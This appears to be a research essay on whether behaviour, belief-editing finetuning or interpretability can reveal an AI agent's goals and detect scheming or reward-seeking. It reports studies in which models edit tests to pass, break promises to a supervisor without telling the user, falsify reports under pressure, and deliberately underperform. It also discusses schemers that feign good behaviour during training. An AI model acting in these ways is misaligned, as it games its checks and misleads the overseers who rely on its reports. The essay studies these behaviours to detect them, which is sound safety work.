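Behaviour cannot always settle which goal an agent has, even given a complete list of the outcomes it might pursue. Some goals call for the same actions in every possible situation, so no test of behaviour can separate them. Others call for the same actions only in training, and testing the agent in a new environment can separate those. Behaviour can settle much of the question, but only if we assume something about how the agent turns its goal into actions. Philosophers disagree about whether anything is left to find out once behaviour has settled all it can.

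### Different rewards, same behaviour

Reinforcement learning starts from a reward and looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that earns as much of it as possible. In inverse reinforcement learning, researchers instead watch an agent, assume that it acts well, and work out which reward it could be maximising. The main difficulty is that many rewards make the observed policy optimal, as Ng and Russell describe in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). For example, The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out that a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it fits any agent.

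Other rewards are more serious rivals. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) proves that we can add a certain kind of term to the reward for moving from state *s* to state *s'* without changing which policies are optimal:

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Φ is called a potential. It gives each state any number we like, except that states where the task ends get zero. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The agent gains potential when it enters a state and gives it back when it leaves, so along any path the added terms cancel except for the first:

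$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big] = -\Phi(s_0)$$

What remains depends only on where the agent starts, so it can't affect which path is best.

Suppose an agent starts in room A and finishes in room C. It can go straight to C or pass through room B. The discount is 0.5, and the potentials are 2 for A, 6 for B and 0 for C.

| Move | Original reward | Added term | New reward |
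|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | 0.5 × 6 − 2 = 1 | 1 |
| B to C | 10 | 0.5 × 0 − 6 = −6 | 4 |
| A to C | 4 | 0.5 × 0 − 2 = −2 | 2 |

With the original reward, the route through B is worth 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5 and the direct route is worth 4. With the new reward, the route through B is worth 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3 and the direct route is worth 2. The agent goes through B in both cases, because that route is worth 1 more than the direct one.

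The two rewards seem to describe different goals, because only the new one rewards the agent for reaching B. Locking the door between B and C, so that an agent that enters B has to stay there, doesn't show which is right. With the original reward, B is now worth nothing, so the agent goes straight to C. With the new reward, the agent would gain 1 on entering B but lose 3 for every further step there, which comes to −2 after discounting, so it also goes straight to C. The two rewards also lead to the same behaviour in every other environment, as long as the discount stays the same.

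A bonus without this structure can easily change what an agent does. Klassen (2016), in slides also titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes an experiment in which a simulated cyclist learned to ride in circles when researchers rewarded it for riding towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away.

### When a new environment helps

Now suppose that the agent gets its 1 point for setting out towards B, whether or not it arrives. In the original rooms it always arrives, so this reward matches the new reward in the table exactly. But suppose the way to B becomes unsafe. The agent now reaches B only 60 per cent of the time and otherwise falls into a pit, which ends the task and is worth nothing in the original reward. The rewards then come apart:

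- With the original reward, setting out for B is worth 0.6 × 5 = 3 and the direct route is worth 4.
- With the new reward, the added term for the fall is 0.5 × 0 − 2 = −2, so setting out is worth 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 2 = 1 and the direct route is worth 2.
- With the reward for setting out, it is worth 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.2, and the direct route is still worth 2.

Only the third agent sets out for B. It behaved just like the others until something happened that had been impossible before.

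*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows how general this is. Suppose rewards can depend on where an action leads, and a new environment changes what can follow that action. Then, for any average value we choose, some reward fits the old behaviour perfectly and gives the action that value in the new environment. The paper also shows that when observers see only the paths an optimal agent takes, the reward is almost unconstrained in the states those paths avoid. CoinRun fits this description because the agents never saw a coin except at the end of a level.

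Researchers can remove much of this ambiguity by choosing environments well. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set aside differences they consider superficial, such as doubling every reward. Their method then identifies a reward over *d* states to within an error ε, using a number of environments that grows only with the logarithm of *d*/ε.

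*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) finds that the behaviour of two agents with the same reward can be enough to identify that reward if they discount the future differently or if their actions have sufficiently different effects. This is consistent with the theorem about potentials because the reward in this work depends only on the state and the action, like the point for setting out towards B. A potential-based term written that way cancels in one environment but usually not in another.

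### Any reward fits if the planner can be anything

These methods assume that the agent plans perfectly, or with errors of a known kind. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They were thinking of people, whose mistakes are systematic, but the mathematics applies to any agent. They describe an agent by a reward *R* and a planner *p*, which turns the reward into a policy π:

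$$p(R) = \pi$$

Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward, some planner connects the two. The proof takes one line, because a planner that ignores its reward and always produces π is enough. An observer who knows the policy perfectly has therefore learned nothing about the reward. Whatever a machine did to serve a person on the basis of behaviour alone, some reward compatible with that behaviour would give it at least half the worst possible regret.

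Consider the corridor agent that always pressed "right". Armstrong and Mindermann's construction gives at least three descriptions of it:

- It has no preferences, and its planner always outputs "right".
- It wants to press "right", and its planner always picks the action it likes best.
- It hates pressing "right", and its planner always picks the action it likes least.

The middle description is the empty goal that was a problem for MacDermott and colleagues' measure. The last is absurd, but the agent's behaviour doesn't rule it out.

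Preferring the simplest description would not rule out the three odd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the reward and the planner. Any pair that fits the behaviour must contain enough information to generate the policy, so it can't be much simpler than the policy. The three odd descriptions add only a few lines of code to the policy, so they are about as simple as a description that fits can be.

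A sensible account of a person would have to be longer, because it would have to record details such as how strongly an irrelevant number affects what people will pay, and why the effect seems larger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible account is longer but do not prove it, and they accept that someone could design a programming language in which it came out shortest. However complicated people are, though, simplicity can hardly distinguish wanting something from wanting to avoid it, because reversing both the reward and the planner takes very little extra code.

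More tests don't help, because reversing both an agent's preferences and the way it acts on them leaves its predicted behaviour unchanged in every environment. Suppose a rat stops pressing a lever when the food it delivers becomes nasty. The usual explanation is that the rat prefers good food and acts to get it. The reversed explanation is that it prefers nasty food but always does what it prefers least, which predicts the same behaviour.

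So the ambiguities differ in what a new environment can reveal:

| How two descriptions differ | Can they predict different behaviour in a new environment? |
|---|---|
| One doubles every reward | Never, for a perfect planner |
| One adds a potential-based term | Never, for a perfect planner with the same discount |
| They reward different things that never happened in training | Yes, once those things can happen |
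| One reverses both the reward and the planner | Never |

Ambiguities about an agent's goal that never affect its behaviour are mostly harmless if we only want to predict what it will do. Cases that didn't come up in training matter more for scheming, because a schemer would behave badly only when it got an opportunity it hadn't had in training.

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that when two seeds diverge, their behaviour always fits two descriptions, one in which they have the same planner and different rewards, and one in which they have the same reward and different planners. For Ramanauskas and Şimşek's maze agents, the first description means that the agents have different goals, and the second could mean that they recognise the same goal in different ways.

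To choose, researchers need a belief about what counts as sensible planning, which observation alone can't supply. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption. People evidently share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about what someone wants and where that person has gone wrong. In a seed study, it seems reasonable to assume that agents of the same design plan alike if they do equally well on separate tests of ability, although the agents that relied on different colour grids show how this assumption could fail. Researchers can also look inside a network, but that has its own difficulties.

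### Flies or black dots

The philosopher Jerry Fodor raised a similar problem about frogs. A frog snaps at flies, and in its pond nearly every small black dot in the air is a fly. A frog that aims at flies and a frog that aims at black dots will catch equally many flies. Fodor argues in *Against Darwinism* that natural selection therefore can't have favoured one aim over the other.

Fodor contrasts this with a grandmother who breeds zinnias to sell. The flowers that fetch the best prices happen to have elaborate roots, so anyone watching her might think she was breeding for roots. But her aim is to make money, so she would switch to zinnias with short roots if they began to sell better. Evolution, unlike her, has no aims. Fodor takes it for granted that creatures have intentions about definite things, and he concludes that there is something seriously wrong with explaining their traits by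 what selection favoured them for.

Another philosopher, Alex Rosenberg, accepts that selection can't separate the two aims but draws the opposite conclusion. Rosenberg (2012), in *How Jerry Fodor slid down the slippery slope to Anti-Darwinism*, says that selection never favours a trait for anything, but only removes what does badly enough. If a harmful gene sits beside a useful one on a chromosome, selection can't remove it until the chromosome happens to break between them. Rosenberg thinks we should stop expecting the frog's aim to have a more exact content, since no physical process could give it one.

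Training works in much the same way. A mouse that always runs to the corner of its maze keeps its high score until a level puts the cheese somewhere else. On Rosenberg's view, there may be no fact about whether the mouse had been pursuing the cheese or the corner up to that point. The same would apply to a maze agent that went to whatever was bright in the red grid. Fodor would presumably insist that there was a fact, if the agent was capable of having intentions.

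### Goal realism and goal reductionism

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope apply this dispute to AI. They define goal realism as the view that a goal inside a system is the fundamental explanation of its behaviour. Goal reductionism is the opposing view that saying a system has a goal only classifies a pattern in what it does. On this view, the system has learned many heuristics that different contexts trigger, and people may find it convenient to sum these up as a goal.

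Belrose and Pope are reductionists, and they offer two arguments that concern how networks work. (Their separate attack on counting possible outcomes doesn't depend on this view.)

The first is that keeping goals separate from the machinery for achieving them is inefficient. Some discussions of scheming imagine a "goal slot" in the network, whose contents could change while that machinery stayed the same. Belrose and Pope quote the researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that such a system would have to keep information that is useless for its present goal in case it was needed for another, and give up shortcuts that work only for the present task. Training a whole network for one task usually gives better results, so Belrose and Pope don't expect training to produce a goal slot.

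This is a good argument against complete separation, but partial separation may take fairly few resources. An agent with a successor representation already keeps rewards separate from predictions, although its predictions depend too much on past journeys to serve as the all-purpose machinery implied by the idea of a goal slot. A network could have something between a successor representation and a goal slot.

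Belrose and Pope also argue that an inner objective need not govern what a system does. They imagine a hospital planner in which a language model proposes several plans for an operation. A second component, trained on past cases, estimates how likely each plan is to end in a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest estimate. The system searches for plans that score well on an explicit objective, but its choices also depend on which plans the language model tends to propose. If it searched through vastly more plans, they think it would probably find ones that get a misleadingly low estimate, such as telling staff to keep cleaning the operating theatre and never operate. They don't think it would blackmail the hospital into cancelling surgery.

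The example shows that we can't infer a system's behaviour from its inner objective. It is less convincing as a general account, because this objective came from records of old operations and nobody trained the system to reduce actual lawsuits. If training had repeatedly rewarded a system for bringing about an outcome, its objective might fit that outcome much better.

### The realist's reply

Two networks could behave identically throughout training even if one has the goal of being helpful and the other has a different goal and has worked out that good behaviour is, for now, the best way to achieve it. Later, an opportunity to pursue that other goal arises, and only the second network takes it. A realist will say that the second network's goal explains both why it behaved well earlier and why it later stopped, just as the grandmother's interest in money explains which flowers she would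 choose in a different market. A summary of the networks' behaviour in training would have missed this difference in their goals.

Belrose and Pope cannot easily dismiss this, because they say training only has to produce systems that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet. A commenter on their essay replies that a schemer could have any goal and still solve every training problem.

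Belrose and Pope answer this in a footnote, where they say that an agent's goal can't change without a change in what it would do in some possible situation. On that view too, the two networks have different goals, because one would take the opportunity and the other wouldn't. They deny only that a goal causes this difference.

The two views still lead to somewhat different expectations. If a single aim controls the second network, it should exploit very different kinds of opportunity, including ones unlike anything in its training. A loose collection of heuristics would more likely produce bad behaviour in some situations and not in others, largely regardless of what the network stood to gain. Researchers could test this. However, the commenter thinks this sort of scheming is far beyond the CoinRun agents, and the same must be true of the maze agents and BERT. The realist's reply is strongest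 for models that understand that they are in training, and none of the seed studies described so far used such models.

### What each view makes of two seeds

Suppose one maze agent goes to the green line and another to the yellow gem. For a reductionist, whether they have different goals depends on how far the difference extends. If it appears with only one pair of objects, it is a local quirk. But if each agent pursues its own kind of object in every test, including tests with blocked paths and devaluation, they have different goals, because a reductionist thinks having different goals just is behaving differently in this systematic way. There is no exact point at which a divergence becomes broad and systematic enough, but that needn't worry someone who thinks of goals as useful summaries.

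For a realist, the same results are strong but inconclusive evidence of different goals. The agents might share a goal but recognise it by different cues. Agents from two seeds could also behave alike on every test researchers think of and still have different goals.

This affects how much a seed study can support the counting argument. A reductionist can quite easily infer different goals from broad divergence in behaviour, but learns little by doing so. "Training leaves goals open" then means that training leaves broad patterns of behaviour open, and we would still need a reason to think that scheming is among them. A realist needs more evidence to infer different goals, but the conclusion is more informative, because knowing a goal inside the network could help us predict its behaviour in situations that nobody has tested.

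### Recovering motives from a short list

In practice, researchers can sometimes infer motives from actions very well. In *Behavioral Inference at Scale*, Starace and Soule had the language model Llama 3.1-8B play characters in a text-based dungeon. Each character had one of four motivations (to gather wealth, stay safe, explore or finish quickly) and one of nine belief systems from Dungeons & Dragons, such as "lawful good" or "chaotic evil". After filtering, they had about 10,000 episodes, and they trained classifiers to infer a character's motivation and belief system from what happened in an episode.

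The classifiers identified the motivation 98 to 100 per cent of the time. The best one identified the belief system only 34 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for guessing. Starace and Soule think this is because many belief systems lead to the same acts. A character might help a stranger out of duty or compassion, or to keep the world in balance. Cruelty and betrayal have fewer explanations, and "chaotic evil" was the easiest belief system to recognise.

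Some of the difficulty may come from the characters themselves. In one example, a "chaotic evil" character reports a cruel prison warden to the authorities, and the scoring system rates this as strongly in character. If the model didn't reliably act on its assigned beliefs, no classifier could have recovered them.

The motivations were much easier to identify than the theory of reward ambiguity might suggest because Starace and Soule had removed most of the ambiguity in advance. The classifier had only four options and thousands of labelled episodes to learn from. The dungeon contained objects designed to separate the options. For instance, a heavy golden idol was worth taking for a character that wanted wealth but not for one in a hurry. Starace and Soule also discarded episodes in which a character strayed too far from its profile. The labels and the design therefore supplied the assumptions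 that, in Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, behaviour can't supply.

In the last round of the experiment, the classifiers could also read the characters' questions, and a character that asks what a sceptre is worth is nearly stating its motive. This probably isn't the main reason the motivations could be identified, though, because they were easy to identify in all the experimental conditions.

The classifiers did much worse when other language models played the characters:

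| Model playing the characters | Motivation identified | Belief system identified |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B, used in training | 100% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59% | 16% |
| Mistral-7B | 60% | 22% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 64% | 11% |

In a separate check, the new models acted out their assigned motives just as faithfully. The classifiers had learned how one model acts out a motive, and what they learned carried over only partly to the others. Copies of one model trained with different seeds would presumably resemble each other more than these four models do, so classifiers might transfer better between them, but Starace and Soule didn't test that.

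When a network's goal is unknown, researchers have no list of goals to choose from and no labelled examples. A classifier trained on four motives will assign one of the four to every agent, including an agent that has none of them. An agent that collected gold only because it believed its grader rewarded gold would look just like one that wanted to be rich, as long as it held that belief.

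## Can changing a model's beliefs reveal what it is aiming at?

Changing a model's beliefs can show whose approval its behaviour depends on. If a model acts differently after researchers change what it believes its grader rewards, that helps to distinguish a model that serves its grader from one that serves its developers, even if the two behaved alike throughout training. The main experiments so far compare stages of one training run, not different seeds, and they don't establish why a model would want to please its grader.

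### Serving the developers or serving the grader

A grader is the automated process that scores a model's answers during reinforcement learning. If the developers want honest answers and the grader rewards honesty, a model that aims to do what the developers want will be honest, and so will a model that aims only for a high score. More training of the same kind can't distinguish the two models, because both already give the answers it rewards.

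In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call a model reward-seeking to the degree that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. Earning high reward isn't enough, since a model could do that through habits that involve no idea of a grader. They therefore change the belief and test whether the behaviour changes with it. This resembles outcome devaluation, except that the researchers change what the model thinks will win approval rather than how much it values approval.

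The easiest way to change the belief is to state the grader's preference in the prompt. When Højmark and colleagues did this, the models tended to follow the grader, but the size of the effect was unreliable, partly because a capable model may suspect a test. In one version, GPT-5.5 favoured the grader's preferred coding style over the users' by 40 percentage points. When the researchers added one line that tends to make models think about being tested, it favoured the users' style by 5 points.

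### Why one new belief is not enough

Their alternative is synthetic document finetuning. Researchers generate thousands of artificial news articles, memos and academic papers that treat a false claim as true, then finetune the model on them. The model learns the claim much as it learned other facts from text, and the later test doesn't have to mention it.

Suppose the documents claim that the grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, to longer for-loops. If the model starts writing more comprehensions, it may be trying to please the grader. But it may have inferred that users like comprehensions too, and be trying to please the users. Højmark and colleagues call this inference belief transfer.

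The researchers ran into this problem in their early experiments. They trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents about a fictional European law that required comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership would want to comply with the law, and wrote comprehensions. In these trials, behaviour shifted by about the same amount whichever authority the documents described, so the shift did not reveal whom a model had learned to please. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the work, adds that the documents might simply make the model more likely to think of comprehensions.

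The solution was to train the model on claims that the grader and the users prefer different things. If a model has learned that the grader favours comprehensions and that users prefer loops, it can't be writing comprehensions to serve the users.

### The test, step by step

Højmark and colleagues call the full procedure contrastive synthetic document finetuning.

1. They choose two authorities, such as the grader and users, and a pair of options that exclude each other, such as comprehensions and loops.
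2. They describe two fictional worlds. In one, the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops. In the other, the preferences are the other way round.
3. A language model turns each description into documents, about 4,600 for each authority, matched in total length and similar in tone. The documents cover what the authorities want but never show an AI system acting on it, because the model might just imitate that.
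4. They finetune one copy of the model on each world.
5. They give both copies the same coding tasks and count how often each one writes comprehensions.

The measure is the difference between the two copies:

$$\Delta = \log\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \log\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}$$

Here *p*₁ is the share of answers using comprehensions in the copy that believes the grader prefers them, and *p*₂ is the same share in the copy that believes the grader prefers loops. Each term uses log-odds because a rate close to 0 or 100 per cent has little room to move. A positive gap means the model's answers shift towards what it believes the grader prefers.

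A simplified model shows what the subtraction achieves. Suppose the log-odds of a comprehension are *b*, plus or minus *g* depending on which option the grader prefers, and plus or minus *d* depending on which the other authority prefers. Then

$$\Delta = (b + g - d) - (b - g + d) = 2(g - d)$$

The term *b* cancels. It covers the model's ordinary habits and any extra prominence that both sets of documents give to comprehensions. The gap measures how much more the grader influences the model than the other authority does. A gap of zero is ambiguous, because the model may ignore both authorities or give them equal weight.

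### Models with known targets

Nobody knows in advance whom an ordinary model is trying to please, so Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights. They trained one version to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the test identified the right authority for all three. For example, when the documents gave the grader and users conflicting preferences, the version trained to please the grader had a gap of 81 percentage points in the grader's favour.

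On three other sets of coding tasks, however, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the version rather than the test, because the original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader and this version had learned its new target less thoroughly than the others. Training had still moved its gap towards users on all four sets of tasks. Their explanation is reasonable, but it means that the test is better for detecting a difference between two related models than for determining whom a single model serves.

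A second check used models that another organisation, Redwood Research, had trained on coding problems scored by automatic tests. The models had learned to cheat by editing the tests, which is a form of reward hacking. Reward hacking need not involve reward-seeking, since a model could learn one trick for passing tests without considering the grader. But in gpt-oss-120b, the mean gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 points before this training to 86 after it. In Kimi K2.5, a model from another developer, it rose from 2 points to 15. Redwood's researchers had separately formed the impression that the training had affected gpt-oss-120b more strongly.

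These gaps concern the choice between comprehensions and loops, and the documents never mentioned editing tests. Learning a rule such as "edit the test file" would not explain why a model started writing the kind of loop it believed its grader liked. The training seems to have taught something more general than such a rule, at least on coding tasks.

### Four checkpoints of o3

The main experiment used o3, one of OpenAI's reasoning models. Højmark and colleagues took four checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved at successive points in training, from a reinforcement learning run for capability that included no safety training. They compared four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and the fictional European law, which they expected to matter least. These form six pairs, and testing each pair on three features of coding style, with two worlds for each feature, required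 36 finetuned copies of every checkpoint.

They averaged the results over 14 coding evaluations. In all three pairings that included the grader, the gap in its favour grew between the earliest and the latest checkpoint, with an estimated probability that rounds to 1.000. The other pairings changed comparatively little. If later checkpoints had only become more willing to obey anyone the documents described, we would not expect the grader to gain so much more than the others.

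The growth was clear on short Python tasks, but on tasks that combined coding with an ethical dilemma, the estimated probability that the grader had gained on users was only 17 per cent.

The choice between single and double quotation marks in code is harmless, so Højmark and colleagues also tested a feature that matters. In one world, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs and OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. In the other, the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership demanded finishing the task at all costs. The model then had a coding task that it could complete only with a certain editing tool, but to get access to the tool, it had to promise a supervisor never to use it.

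| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded task completion | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

A second test, which pressured the model to falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern. In one run of the first test, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership counted any broken commitment as a failure, reasoned that the grader would want the task finished, and broke its promise without telling the user.

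The early checkpoint's figures need careful interpretation because it had broken its promise far more often before finetuning, and both sets of documents lowered the rate. Højmark and colleagues suspect that so much text about honesty made the model more honest, whatever the text said about the grader. The late checkpoint's 87 per cent, by contrast, was close to its rate before finetuning, so the documents didn't teach it to break promises. It already broke them, and it mostly stopped when it came to believe that the grader rewarded honesty.

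This general push towards honesty makes the individual rates hard to interpret, but the difference between the early checkpoint's two rates is more informative. Neither rate was close to zero, so the gap could have been larger if the grader had mattered more.

### Did the later model just remember more?

Later checkpoints also mentioned the documents more often in their reasoning, and a model can't follow a preference it doesn't recall. The wider gap might therefore reflect better memory rather than a different aim.

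To check whether better recall explained the growing gap, Højmark and colleagues kept only the answers in which the model had correctly recalled what an authority wanted. The gap still grew in all three grader pairings, with a probability of at least 0.997. But on the ten evaluations they had added to their original four, this filter kept at most 1.1 per cent of the early checkpoint's answers, so the comparison depends on a small and possibly unusual sample. Better recall probably explains some but not all of the gap's growth.

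Graders may also be more closely related to coding than users or company leaders are. A model that thinks harder about code might then think of graders more often without aiming more strongly for their approval. Højmark and colleagues suggest setting the grader against Python's official style guide, which is at least as closely related to coding, but they have not yet run that test.

### From checkpoints to seeds

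The o3 results come from a single training run. They show that a model's apparent target can change as training continues, but not whether the target would differ if OpenAI repeated the run with another seed. A second run might have produced the same rise, a smaller one or none.

The method would suit a seed study well. Researchers would repeat the reinforcement learning with several seeds, check that the models scored about equally in training, and then give each one the same documents and tasks. Any bias in the documents, such as a more believable account of the grader than of users, would affect every seed and largely cancel out in the comparison. The table gives invented results for five seeds, as gaps in log-odds. A positive number means the model favours the first authority named.

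| Seed | Grader against users | Grader against developers | Users against developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3.0 | +2.5 | −0.5 |
| B | +2.8 | +2.6 | −0.2 |
| C | −2.5 | +0.3 | +2.8 |
| D | From −2 to +2, depending on the task | From −2 to +2, depending on the task | From −2 to +2, depending on the task |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Seeds A and B both put the grader first, so they appear to share a target. Seed C puts users first. If it did so for every feature of coding style and on many kinds of task, that would be good evidence that A and C have different targets, and much better than a difference in accuracy.

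Seed D has no stable target, at least among these three. It may follow whatever cue each task brings up. Seed E's zeros could mean that it ignores all three authorities, weighs them equally, or never recalls the documents while working.

If each authority has a fixed influence, as in the simplified model above, the second column should equal the sum of the first and the third. It does for seeds A, B and C. Real gaps wouldn't match exactly, but a large mismatch would suggest that the seed had no single ranking. We can also check whether the three features of coding style give the same ranking. They mostly did in the versions of gpt-oss-120b with known targets, although each comparison used only three pairs of authorities.

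Researchers would have to check recall separately, which is hard because poor recall can result from a model's aims as well as from a failure of memory. After learning both sets of documents, the model trained to please OpenAI's leadership correctly reported what European law called for only 27 per cent of the time. When it learned the documents about the law alone, it was right every time. Finetuning each seed on one authority's documents at a time would show whether it could learn them.

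Finetuning also involves chance. Højmark and colleagues repeated one finetuning run five times on a smaller model, with a slightly different selection of documents each time. The final rates ranged from 82 to 86 per cent. With 200 to 245 usable answers per run, we would expect a range of five or six points from sampling the answers alone, so finetuning seems to have added little variation. At that sample size, the gaps for two seeds would need to differ by about 10 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. That figure is probably a minimum, because any two of the five runs shared more than 80 per cent of their documents, which may have made their results more alike.

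Ten seeds with 36 copies each would require 360 finetuned models, though a study of one pair of authorities would need only 60. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes a method that might reduce these numbers. It finetunes a model once, on many examples, to treat any claim inside a special tag in its prompt as true. This works nearly as well as finetuning separately for each claim on some evaluations, but falls short on others. It would also put the claim back in the prompt, where a model might again suspect a test.

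### Does the finetuning change what it measures?

The test uses finetuned copies to draw conclusions about the original model. Højmark and colleagues found that the finetuning weakened the preferences of the gpt-oss-120b versions with known targets, but didn't change which authority each model favoured most. In a set of conflicts unrelated to coding style, these models acted for their own authority in about 70 per cent of cases before the finetuning and 37 to 46 per cent afterwards. Each still favoured its own authority about three times as often as either of the others.

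In a follow-up post, *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, members of the team reply that the documents only state facts about the authorities and never demonstrate behaviour, and that the test recovered targets they had planted themselves. They accept that they never compared the original and finetuned models across a broad range of unrelated prompts, and propose doing so.

The post also describes an attempt to teach a model a belief that went wrong. The team tried to teach Kimi K2.5 that developers would make it unlearn its abilities if it scored too well on a benchmark. They wanted to see whether it would deliberately do badly. It sometimes did, but because it believed the unlearning had already happened and it could no longer do well.

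Other researchers have had mixed results with finetuning on synthetic documents. In *Propensities Please* (2026), a model that had learned a false belief about oversight deliberately underperformed in 86 per cent of tests in one condition, up from 47 per cent. It never did so in a plain condition where the belief wasn't relevant, so the finetuning had not simply made it perform worse everywhere. But *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) cites evidence that such finetuning harms a model's abilities and makes its preferences less coherent. In a seed study, such damage could make a seed with a definite target look like seed D.

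Jose and Stastny (2026) make the most specific criticism in *Shallow Beliefs*. They trained a model on documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable, hoping the model would not become misaligned in other ways if it later learned to hack. The model spoke of hacking more favourably but still became broadly misaligned. They conclude that synthetic documents work predictably when they add a new association, but not when they contradict an old one.

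If they are right, the results on coding style are more reliable than the result on honesty. A model probably has no firm belief about which quotation marks its grader prefers, but it is much more likely to believe that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, which one of the two worlds contradicts. The late checkpoint's gap of 78 points is too large to dismiss, but this conflict may have affected its exact size.

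### Suspicion and a failed replication

A model that realised its new beliefs were false could hide its goals, just as it could if it realised a claim in its prompt was false. Højmark and colleagues used other language models to search about 80,000 answers for signs of suspicion, then checked the most likely cases by hand. They found one answer in which a model wrote that the information might be a red herring. The search could find only doubts that a model had written down. Højmark and colleagues are also unsure whether the method will keep working on more capable models.

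*11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* describes an attempt to implant the same information faster by training a model to imitate a copy that had it in the prompt. The model learned the information quickly, but it also learned that the information was fake.

The trend found in o3 did not appear in Olmo 3, the first open model tested for it. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) used this model, whose developers published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Perhaps Olmo's training doesn't encourage reward-seeking, in which case the o3 result may depend on how OpenAI trains its models. Or perhaps the finetuning didn't work well enough. Højmark and colleagues needed many rounds of adjustment to get reliable results, and they warn that this would make a null result on a new model hard to interpret. For the same reason,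 the method can't yet show that a model is free of reward-seeking.

### Approval as an end or as a means

The main limitation for the argument about scheming is that even perfect finetuning would not distinguish a model that wants the grader's approval for its own sake from a schemer, which wants approval only to avoid being changed so that it can pursue some other goal later. Both will follow the grader whenever they believe that the grader's opinion matters. In the invented table, seed A could want approval for its own sake and seed B could be a schemer, and their gaps would still look alike.

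*11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* accepts that all the team's results fit either motive, though it says the first describes current models better. It proposes changing a different belief, about whether the grader can affect what the model achieves in the long run. For example, the documents might claim that the grader still gives scores but that nobody uses them to change the model.

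| What the model wants | New belief about what the grader prefers | New belief that the grader's scores have no consequences |
|---|---|---|
| To do what its developers intend | No change | No change |
| The grader's approval for its own sake | Follows the new preference | Still follows the grader |
| The grader's approval as a means to something else | Follows the new preference | Stops following the grader |

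The last column may not separate the motives cleanly. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that focusing on reward alone overlooks similar motives that are at least as plausible. For example, a model might care about whether training reinforces its behaviour rather than about its score. Like a schemer, it would stop following a grader whose scores had no effect on training, even though it had no further plan. A schemer that suspected the documents were false would also have good reason to keep pleasing the grader.

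## Can interpretability show that two seeds have different goals?

Interpretability research, which examines a network's internal workings, can't yet show that two seeds have different goals. Researchers have used the internals of individual networks to predict how each would treat unfamiliar inputs, and they have changed an agent's plans by editing its internal activity. Neither result identifies a goal, but a seed study could combine the methods to look for one.

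Behavioural tests need a situation in which the seeds act differently. If one seed is a schemer, nobody may want to create that situation, so it would help to find the difference in goals beforehand.

### Predicting a rule from attention

The closest existing test is *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, in which Li, Kaufmann and colleagues trained hundreds of small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Two rules fitted each training task equally well. They examined the networks only on inputs like those in the training data and tried to tell which rule each had learned.

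In the first task, a network labels a string of brackets true or false. A counting rule accepts any string with as many closing brackets as opening ones. A nesting rule also requires every closing bracket to have a matching opening bracket before it. The string "(())" passes both rules and "()))" fails both. Training used only strings that both rules label the same way. The string "())(" passes only the counting rule, because it has two brackets of each kind but in the wrong order.

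Li and colleagues trained 270 networks, varying the starting weights, the order of the examples and settings such as the number of layers. All labelled at least 99 per cent of familiar strings correctly. On unfamiliar strings, 66 networks followed the counting rule without exception, 28 followed the nesting rule at least 90 per cent of the time, and many others fell in between.

Another 18 networks labelled the unfamiliar strings by their first bracket alone. They can't have relied on this rule in training, where it gives the wrong answer for half of the false strings. Li and colleagues suggest that the rule was left over from an early stage of training, and that the networks had learned to suppress it only on familiar strings. So a network doesn't always follow the same rule out of distribution as it did in training.

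To predict the rule, they looked at attention heads, the parts of a transformer that control how much it draws on each position in its input. Call a position a violation if more brackets have closed than opened by that point. In "()))", the last two positions are violations. If *o*(*j*) and *c*(*j*) are the numbers of opening and closing brackets up to position *j*, and *a*(*j*) is the attention a head gives that position at the end of the string, the head tracks violations when some threshold *t* separates them from the other positions:

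$$a(j) \ge t \iff o(j) < c(j)$$

A head also counts if it gives violations less attention than everything else. The researchers looked for heads that tracked violations in at least 80 per cent of the familiar strings that had both kinds of position. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96 per cent of those with such a head favoured the nesting rule on unfamiliar strings, but only 68 per cent of those that favoured the nesting rule had such a head.

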